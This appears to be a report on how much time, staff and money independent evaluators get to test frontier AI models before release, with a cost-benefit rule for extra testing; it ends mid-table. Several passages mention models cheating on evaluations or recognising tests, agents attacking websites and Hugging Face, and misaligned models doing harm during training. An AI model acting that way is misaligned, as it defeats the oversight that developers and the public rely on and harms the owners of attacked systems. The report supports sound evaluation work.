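# The cost of late safety work when frontier AI models are released faster than they can be tested

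## What has to be weighed when safety work runs late?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models and sell access to them. Before a release, company staff and some outside testers examine the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and engineers build protections against the problems they find. If this work is unfinished by the release date, the developer must either release the model on partial evidence or hold it back, and both choices have drawbacks.

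### The work between training and release

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A capability evaluation measures ability, such as whether the model could help someone break into a company's network or build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this from a safety evaluation, which measures how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm when given a particular request. If a model proves very capable at hacking, the developer may make it refuse certain tasks for the general public. If it lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

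In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave or its safeguards fail. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes testers using misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. A model may answer the first question properly but give harmful information after the user gradually shifts the context, so a fixed list of single questions can miss a weakness that a persistent tester would find. Google DeepMind combines automated safety evaluations with manual red-teaming by specialist teams.

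Developers still do much of the testing themselves, but outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and think of tests that the developer's staff did not. These evaluators include non-profits such as METR and SecureBio and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

A safeguard is a technical measure or procedure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Monitoring is when a developer watches a model in use to catch misuse or changes in behaviour. Most developers do this work in-house. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team that writes the usage policy, influences training, tests for harmful outputs, enforces the policy in real time and identifies new kinds of misuse.

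An audit is broader than a test of one model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic review of an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims, in which a qualified party gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An audit can therefore cover how a company protects its models from theft, how its staff use unreleased models and how its managers make safety decisions. In September 2026, California adopted a narrower legal definition in two new laws, under which a covered AI audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that the laws do not require any developer to obtain one. A panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom has since recommended mandatory testing by independent auditors,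 according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

These activities overlap. Developers evaluate and adjust a model while they are still training it, and they repeat the tests on versions close to the final one. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before the release decision. The cycle can work well. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. But finding a flaw on the last day is much less useful than finding it three weeks earlier, because the developer still has to repair it and test the repair. Monitoring and repeated audits continue after release, since changes to the model, the surrounding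 software or how people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

A missed finding is a dangerous capability or flaw that the model has and the evaluation did not detect. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false negative, the statistical term. A missed finding leads to harm and to a later, usually more expensive repair. Much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the release decision: users, businesses that build on the model, and strangers whom a misused or misbehaving model injures. The developer also loses customers, pays for repairs and faces legal liability, though nobody yet knows how large that liability will be. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked business and government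 websites while developers were testing their hacking ability. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI to make it legally responsible for attacks by its agents. If he wins, developers will pay for more of the harm that missed findings cause.

When a release is delayed, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its place in the market, and would-be users go without whatever the model would have done for them during that time. These losses are separate from the cost of testing, so a week's delay to a popular model would be expensive even if every evaluator worked for free. Evaluators can also cause needless delay through false positives, when they overestimate a model's dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time and resources reduce these errors too, because evaluators can re-run tests and interpret the results with more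 context.

Evaluation capacity requires spending on people, computing power and secure access to the model. This includes the developer's own staff, who must set up that access and oversee the outside evaluators. Deeper evaluations cost more because an auditor who takes fewer of a company's statements on trust has more to check. Developers commonly pay outside evaluators under contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes this arrangement and its critics. One critic, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, wants companies and governments to pool the money instead, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. METR told NPR that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, so other funders cover most of its costs.

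More testing capacity can partly replace waiting. Two teams working side by side may find in one week what a single team would find in two, in which case a larger evaluation budget allows an earlier release. The time saved is limited because some tests must follow others and a new team needs time to learn the system.

### A rule for one more week

Suppose that a model is ready for release except for its unfinished testing, and that the developer can release it now or test for another week. Four quantities decide which is better:

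- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw that nobody has detected.
- d is the chance that another week of testing finds the flaw, if there is one.
- H is the harm that the developer avoids by finding it before release.
- C is the cost of waiting a week.

The chance that the flaw exists and that the week's testing finds it is p × d. Multiplying by H gives the expected benefit of the week, and so another week is worth its cost while

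**p × d × H > C**

H is smaller than the total harm the flaw could do. If the developer would discover the flaw a few days after release and could fix it quickly, finding it beforehand prevents only those few days of harm. If staff already use the model inside the company, delaying its public release does not prevent harm there. Strictly, the cost of the week's testing should be added to C on the right-hand side.

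An example with invented figures shows the scale. Let p be 0.05, d be 0.2 and H be $10 billion. The week then has one chance in a hundred of averting a $10 billion loss, which is worth $100 million on average, and the developer should wait if the delay costs less than that. The limit moves in direct proportion to each term:

| Case (invented figures, H = $10 billion) | p | d | Highest weekly cost of waiting that testing justifies |
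|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.2 | $100 million |
| Flaw ten times less likely | 0.005 | 0.2 | $10 million |
| Testing ten times less likely to find it | 0.05 | 0.02 | $10 million |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.02 | $1 million |

The two middle rows give the same limit for very different models. When p is 0.005, the expected harm from the flaw is $50 million, and the case for waiting is weak because the model is probably sound. When p is 0.05 and d is 0.02, the expected harm is $500 million, and waiting has little value only because the tests are poor at finding the flaw. The inequality determines only whether to continue the present testing. When d is low, more of the same tests may not be worth the delay, but there can still be a strong case for better tests, stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The sizes of H and C, and how low d falls when evaluators are short of time, are empirical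 questions.

The same arithmetic gives the value of extra capacity. If a second team would raise d from 0.2 to 0.3 within the same week, with no change to the release date, its work is worth up to 0.05 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $50 million.

Software engineers have used this kind of reasoning since the 1980s. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) restates a result that S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows published in 1988 for a program with an unknown number of bugs. In its simplest version, testing should stop when the expected saving from another day of testing falls to the cost of that day. The expected saving is the expected number of remaining bugs, times the rate at which testers discover each one, times the saving from fixing a bug before release. The cost includes both the testing and the lost opportunity to release. The paper applies the rule to simulated data with 1,250 bugs,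 where a day of testing costs five times what an early fix saves. Testing stops after 82 days, with about 261 bugs still in the program. Releasing with known imperfections is right in that case because each remaining bug costs little. A single flaw in a frontier model may cost much more, so H matters far more for AI.

Search theory adds a way to choose among tests. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, an operations-research paper, considers an object hidden in one of several boxes. Each box has its own chance of holding the object, chance that a search finds it if it is there, and cost per search. When every find earns the same reward, the best strategy either stops or searches a box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Similarly, if the possible flaws are about equally harmful, evaluators with a few days left do best to start with the test that has the highest chance of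 finding a flaw per unit of cost.

When a week of testing turns up no problems, that is evidence that the model is sound. In the invented example, one clean week lowers p from 0.05 to about 0.040 and the limit from $100 million to about $81 million. After four clean weeks, the limit is about $42 million. If d stays constant, the rule therefore leads to a stopping point even if the cost of waiting never rises.

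The other complication is a reason to wait longer. Evaluators may need a week to build their tools before they can find anything, so d is zero in the first week and high in the second. Judged alone, the first week is not worth its cost. But suppose the second week would have a 0.4 chance of finding the flaw, and each week of waiting costs $60 million. The two weeks together then bring an expected benefit of $200 million for $120 million. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* covers a related search in which, under certain conditions, the best stopping rule has to take several future steps into account. Charnock and colleagues observe that AI evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or build the software a particular test needs. In such cases p × d × H should cover the whole block of work, and C the whole delay.

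### Why a developer and society can reach different answers

A developer and a government could accept the same inequality and still disagree about a release. If the developer in the starting case expects to bear a tenth of the harm, its own H is $1 billion, and another week is worth at most $10 million to it. If the delay would cost the developer $40 million, it is better off releasing. For society as a whole, H is still $10 billion and the week is worth up to $100 million, so waiting is better unless the delay costs society more than that.

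The cost of waiting also differs between the developer and society, and either may lose more. If customers switch to a rival's similar model, the developer loses their business, but they still get most of what they wanted, so society loses less than the developer does. If no similar model exists, users may lose far more than the developer loses in sales. A developer's cost of waiting also depends on what its rivals do. Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry about audits, that companies that pay for them could lose ground to those that don't.

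Disagreement over p and d is harder to resolve because the people with the best information also have a stake in the answer. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. Narrowing the scope lowers d, and signing off early means assuming a smaller p than the evidence warrants. Outside evaluators have a stake too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Many outsiders also see too little of a model to judge it well, so their estimates aren't always better.

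Developers do not have a common standard for how much risk is acceptable either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how they could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Some regulatory frameworks already require a company to explain its decision to deploy a model. If that explanation included values for p, d, H and C, a regulator could tell whether the company thought its model was safe, thought further testing would not help, or had left other people's losses out of its calculation.

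## How much time do evaluators get before a release?

The chance that another week of testing finds a flaw depends partly on how long evaluators have already had the model. Developers disclose this for only some models, usually in the system card, a document they publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. Some evaluators, including METR, also give dates in their own reports.

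The evaluation window is the time between an evaluator's first access to the model and the date the results are due. If the evaluation needs more time than that, the difference is the time shortfall.

### Windows from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, lists the disclosed testing windows for models from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, advising anyone who needs verified figures to go to the original documents. Most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's report, which makes errors easier to catch, but the figures are still second-hand.

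| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time reported | Business days | Share of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment from August 2022; length of access not stated | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | – | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | – | – |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 8 | 40% |
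| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week | 5 | 25% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 to 15 | 55–75% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | 25% at most |
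| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 | 25% |
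| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | 30% |

A week counts as five business days, and testing periods given as dates include the first and last day. The row for o3 and o4-mini has a range because OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. The two agree if OpenAI counted business days.

Thirteen rows have enough detail to calculate the evaluators' time in business days, and the median is five. Only METR's work on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 lasted more than two weeks. The three oldest rows are hard to compare with the rest because they describe whole testing programmes. For instance, OpenAI's red-teamers had access to various snapshots of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, more than a month after the launch, but nobody has stated how long any one of them had access.

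The table includes only models with a published testing duration, and many others had outside testing of unknown length. Developers may be more willing to disclose a long window than a short one, in which case the typical window is even shorter than the table suggests. But evaluators who had little time have good reason to mention it when they explain the limits of their findings, so short windows could also be overrepresented.

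Several of the evaluations ended only days before launch. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before its launch. The UK institute's eight days of testing Claude Opus 4.5 would have ended about four days before the model came out, and METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. In that time a developer could tighten a filter or postpone the launch, but it would struggle to retrain the model and test it again.

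### The yardstick of 20 business days

The most specific official figure for how long an evaluation should take is at least 20 business days. It comes from the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can sign and use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to the most advanced models on the EU market. Its Appendix 3.4 commits signatories to giving evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The 20-day minimum is given as an example of what is appropriate for most of the large-scale risks the chapter covers and most evaluation methods. Appendix 3.5 extends the commitment to independent outside evaluators.

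AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In the passage miclchen quotes, it also uses the figure of 20 business days, describing at least that much time as "often necessary" for assessing substantially novel systems.

The Code's wording is looser than the 20-day requirement Charnock and colleagues describe. The appropriate time depends on the risk and on how new the evaluation method is, so a developer could argue that a familiar test of a slightly improved model needs less than 20 days. The Code also waives outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. A short window is therefore not in itself a breach, and several windows in the table predate the Code.

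Appendix 3.4 gives no calculation for its figure of 20 days. Independent experts led the drafting and revised the text over several rounds with comments from developers and civil society, so the figure is an informed judgement about how long the work takes. AEF-1 is only weak support for it, because evaluators benefit from longer access and are likely to ask for it.

If an evaluation does need 20 business days, the UK institute's three working days on Claude Opus 4.6 were 17 days too few, or 15% of the time needed. The median window of five days would be 15 days too short. METR's three weeks on GPT-5, or 15 business days, would be 75% of the time needed and five days too short.

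These results depend on the start and end dates chosen. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 (a saved version of a model that the developer may still change) on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, a period of 17 business days, or 85% of the 20-day yardstick. The period from 10 July to the day before the release on 7 August contains 20 business days, so METR would have had the full period if its access continued throughout. miclchen could not tell from public information whether it did.

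Access dates can also make a testing window look longer than it was. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for outside parties, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. It had at most eight business days before Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, and it has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than the time between access and launch.

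Halving the time evaluators get can more than halve the testing they do, because a new evaluation has to be designed before it can be run. As an invented example, suppose an evaluation takes eight days to design and debug, eight to run and four to analyse. A team with 15 days could design and debug it, run three-eighths of the tests and analyse the results. A team with three days would still be designing it when time ran out, though it could get some results if it already had suitable tests from an earlier model.

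The number of people also matters. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, which is a lot of work for any testing window, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly an independent evaluator.

### What more time allows evaluators to do

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have a model for one to three weeks can often find only its obvious vulnerabilities. They use public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and basic prompting and red-teaming. The results give them a rough idea of whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and give outsiders some assurance. But evaluators usually have no time to repeat a test that breaks down, so a low score may reflect a faulty test or a poor choice of prompts.

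With a longer window, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, correct them and run them enough times to reduce the effect of chance on the results. The paper assumes that the number of staff stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. It draws on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and does not measure how many flaws evaluators find in one week or in four. It therefore supports the view that d, the chance of finding a flaw, rises with time, but provides no value of d to use in the inequality.

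Existing tests were not enough for Apollo to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one from Apollo. The missing assessment is not evidence that the model was safe or dangerous, so it should not change p, the chance of an undetected flaw.

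New tests are becoming more necessary for another reason. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise them. Apollo had raised a similar concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of the tests. Evaluators have to find out how a model would behave if it did not suspect a test, and last year's experiments may not help.

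Developers have practical reasons to keep windows short, since a short evaluation fits a release schedule more easily and ties up fewer of their staff. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change considerably over 20 business days, so evaluators who start early may test a version too different from the one customers get. For example, METR spent its seven days on GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint.

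A developer can reduce this drawback of early access by giving evaluators an early version of the model and then the final one. Evaluators could build their tests on the early version and repeat the most important ones on the final version. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, but it had only eight days for both.

Evaluators also need sufficient access to the model and information about it. Charnock and colleagues combine these needs with time in three access levels:

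| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, including on versions without safety training | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they can also train the model further on their own data and see how probable it considered each output | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
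| AL3 | White-box: they can also examine and alter its internal computations | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

AL1 is meant to match the Code's "best practice", and the paper takes its time requirement from the Code, not from what developers have done. Most of the windows in the table are far shorter. As of January 2026, no developer appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, so there was no precedent for the time AL3 requires. There was also no precedent for outsiders doing white-box testing of closed models. The paper considers AL2 clearly feasible because developers have already offered many of its elements separately and can manage the security risks with existing safeguards.

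Deeper access can make up for some lost time. If evaluators can see the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, they need fewer repeated runs to estimate how often it will give a dangerous one. The effect of extra information is less clear, because evaluators with only a few days may not have time to read it, but the right document can help them interpret their results faster. Most forms of deeper access also take time to use, so a developer that gives evaluators deeper access for three days may get little additional evidence.

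### Has testing time fallen?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report had eight sources and that the short deadlines applied to OpenAI's staff and outside groups. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers of GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of newer models had less than a week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says the GPT-4 testers discovered some worrying capabilities only after two months.

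The sources believed OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and they also complained about the depth of testing. OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to check for misuse such as biological weapons development. Building them requires special datasets, further training and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model.

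OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires the further training its critics wanted, and that it documents its methods. Automation could reasonably explain part of the reduction in testing time, because a computer can run a finished test much faster than people can. It is a less convincing explanation for the customised tests, where much of the time goes into preparing data and consulting specialists.

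Some testers of OpenAI's o3 told the Financial Times that they had less than a week with the model, while METR had between two and three weeks. Both can be right, because OpenAI can give different groups access at different times. One group's testing period can therefore be a misleading measure of how long a developer tested a model.

Judging by testers' accounts, evaluators probably had less time with the models of late 2024 than with GPT-4, though the size of the decline is uncertain. The table shows no clear trend after that. The median window was five business days for models released from September 2024 to April 2025, and five and a half for those from August 2025 to April 2026. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with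 Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. With so few cases and several different evaluators, the circumstances of one release could easily account for a change of this size. Anthropic said the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 were made at "fairly short notice".

More recently, in July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also ran into usage limits on access they shared with other testers, which reduced what they could do in the time they had. The article does not identify these testers or the models they worked on, so their accounts cannot be added to the table.

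The shortfall in testing time can grow even if evaluators get the same number of days before each release. If newer models can do longer and more complicated tasks, evaluators need harder tests, which take longer to build and run. Five days may have covered more of the necessary work in 2024 than in 2026. The 20-day yardstick, which dates from 2025, may need revision for the same reason.

Chan says the windows are short because access is voluntary, so outside evaluators are in a weak position to insist on another two weeks. Some evaluators would prefer to test models during training, well before the pressure of a launch date. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also argues for this on safety grounds, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage while its developer is still training it or testing it internally. Testing immediately before the public release would be too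 late to prevent that damage, even if evaluators had a full 20 days.

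## How much evaluation capacity is there, and what does it cost?

The amount of testing that fits into a five-day window depends on how many qualified people do the work, how much computing power they have and how freely they can use the model. Most qualified testers outside the developers work for small non-profits and a few government bodies. Donors gave some of the non-profits far more money in 2026 than before, but METR, the best known of them, has struggled to hire.

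### Staff and funding

METR ran seven of the 16 evaluations in the previous section's table. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and 30 in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* CNBC (2026) reported that it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026. Its headcount grew at most 2.5-fold in two and a half years.

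METR's funding grew faster. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. The two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay their commitments over several years. Even so, $71 million is far more than METR had sought. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all.

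METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring was the main limit on METR's work. She said that fundraising limited hiring to some degree, because METR competes for staff with AI companies whose pay was rising steeply. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, she later told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding and still could not find enough researchers. She said this before the $71 million announcement, when METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. At that rate, $71 million would pay for about 140 years of one researcher's work, before any other costs.

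Other organisations have grown too, but much of their work is not pre-release safety testing. Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It builds benchmarks for how well models perform tasks in particular industries. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress and runs mathematics benchmarks, lists a $22.7 million grant from October 2026 on its *Support us* page. CNBC also names Apollo Research and Transluce among the small groups whose help Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking.

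The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation add publicly funded capacity. The EU AI Office is responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on the most capable models, but Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, says the office lacks the capacity to enforce the standards on manipulation. Non-profits are helping, and Founders Pledge lists grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI, which is developing manipulation tests for the office's consortium, and $200,000 to Apart Research, which is running such tests over six months.

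Headcounts also overstate how many people are free to test the next model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers March to June of that year and lists one pre-deployment evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's staff spent much of those months on other work, including a joint risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reviews of companies' own risk assessments, and research on how to measure AI abilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, not audits, and names the science of evaluations as METR's top priority.

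### New demand from laws and pledges

California's two new laws prepare for more auditing without requiring it. Senate Bill 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards independent verification. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would add testing requirements to federal law.

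The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to outside evaluation in many cases, which already adds to demand for evaluators. But it excuses developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators can reduce the outside testing it requires, even if the models have become more dangerous.

AI companies created the most immediate demand for evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator has access to the developer's documents, staff and unreleased models for longer than a pre-release test allows. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR, the document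 signalled that the government would not regulate for now.

Anthropic has done the most to carry out its pledge. It announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. By mid-October it had also agreed to give six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

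Six researchers are a large share of METR's staff but a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in more checking, but the arithmetic supports his concern. If each of the six signatories of the White House document took six METR researchers, they would need 36 of its fewer than 50 staff. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter suggesting that each developer give access to several groups. Two groups of six at each company would require 72 people.

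The number of people needed also depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. The first level corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second uses more non-public information and examines the company more broadly, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Moving all the leading developers from the first level to the second would require more auditors even if the number of companies and models stayed the same.

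METR would prefer to assess whole companies periodically. It considers this much more promising for addressing risks from misaligned models (models whose aims differ from what their developers intended) than assessing a single model at its public release. The workload would then depend more on the number of companies than on how often each releases a model. But periodic assessments cannot fully replace testing each new model, because a capability may first appear between assessments.

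### What an evaluation costs

Public accounts of evaluations tend to give staff numbers and dates, not prices. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. At $503,000 a year each, the top of the advertised range, those 44 person-weeks would cost about $426,000 in salaries. The actual salaries may well have been lower, but the estimate leaves out support staff, computing and other overheads.

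A small investigation costs much less. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. At the same rate, their salaries would come to about $35,000. The two projects give an idea of the range of costs, though neither was a standard pre-release evaluation.

Salaries have probably risen since 2024, when METR advertised a research scientist job at $158,000 to $365,000. The later maximum of $503,000 is 38% higher, though it may apply to a more senior job.

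These sums are small compared with the $50 million that a second team was worth in the first section's invented example. If the avoidable harm were $200 million instead of $10 billion, the second team would still be worth $1 million, more than twice the salary cost of METR's 11-week project. Nobody has measured how much a second team raises the chance of finding a flaw, but the increase would have to be very small for salaries alone to exceed the benefit.

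Computing power is another large expense, which developers often cover by giving evaluators free use of their models. A theft in March 2026 gives some idea of the amounts. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, attackers stole a digital key to METR's account with a model developer and used $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR failed to notice partly because its own experiments use so many tokens, the small pieces of text that developers count to measure and charge for use. In July 2026, Epoch AI's donors gave it a computing budget of $600,000 as well.

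Evaluations are getting more expensive because evaluators now test agents on long tasks. An agent may spend hours reading files, writing code, running it and correcting its mistakes, and evaluators have to repeat each task many times to estimate how often the agent succeeds. Axios reports that some larger cybersecurity benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build.

Evaluators cannot always pay to exceed the usage limits on their shared access to an unreleased model. Suppose an evaluation needs 10,000 runs and the cap allows 500 a day. The evaluation takes 20 days however many people work on it. In a five-day window, the team can complete a quarter of the runs, or an eighth if it shares the cap equally with another team. The developer could remove this bottleneck by raising the cap, but it would give up some computing capacity that it could otherwise use or sell.

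Human baselines take money and time. To judge a task's difficulty, evaluators can pay skilled people to attempt it and record how long they need. This was manageable when the hardest tasks took a few hours, but METR reports that AI agents can now complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. If three people each spent 200 hours on one task at $100 an hour (also invented figures), a single baseline would cost $60,000. The work would take each person five weeks, so evaluators would have to finish the baseline before they received the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

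New test material can cost even more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy information about these flaws on a market where, according to Canal, the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 could cost $1 million to $2 million. The set may not stay useful for long, because the flaws lose much of their value as a test once their details become public.

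One AI company suggested a cheaper option, which was to let its model look for new flaws on the open internet. That would move some of the cost from the evaluator to the owners of the systems the model attacked.

Evaluators also have to protect their access to unreleased models. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly to reach frontier models through them. METR (2026) believes that neither this attack nor the theft in March exposed sensitive information. It has since hired a head of security and is expanding its security staff, which makes testing safer but uses money that would otherwise pay for research.

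### When can more data replace deeper access?

An evaluator who lacks one resource can sometimes use more of another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how far this substitution works in three simulated audits. In each, the auditor was represented by a probe, a small neural network trained to answer a question about a model using information about that model.

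Goyal and colleagues varied data, compute and access to the model. Data was the number of queries the auditor could put to the model, and compute was the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters, or adjustable values. At the lowest level of access, the probe had access only to the model's output. The next level added the raw scores or probabilities behind the output, and higher levels added the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. They trained probes with different combinations of these resources and tested them on examples held back from training. Two combinations with the same accuracy give an exchange rate between resources, such as how many extra queries make up for the loss of a hidden layer.

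| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
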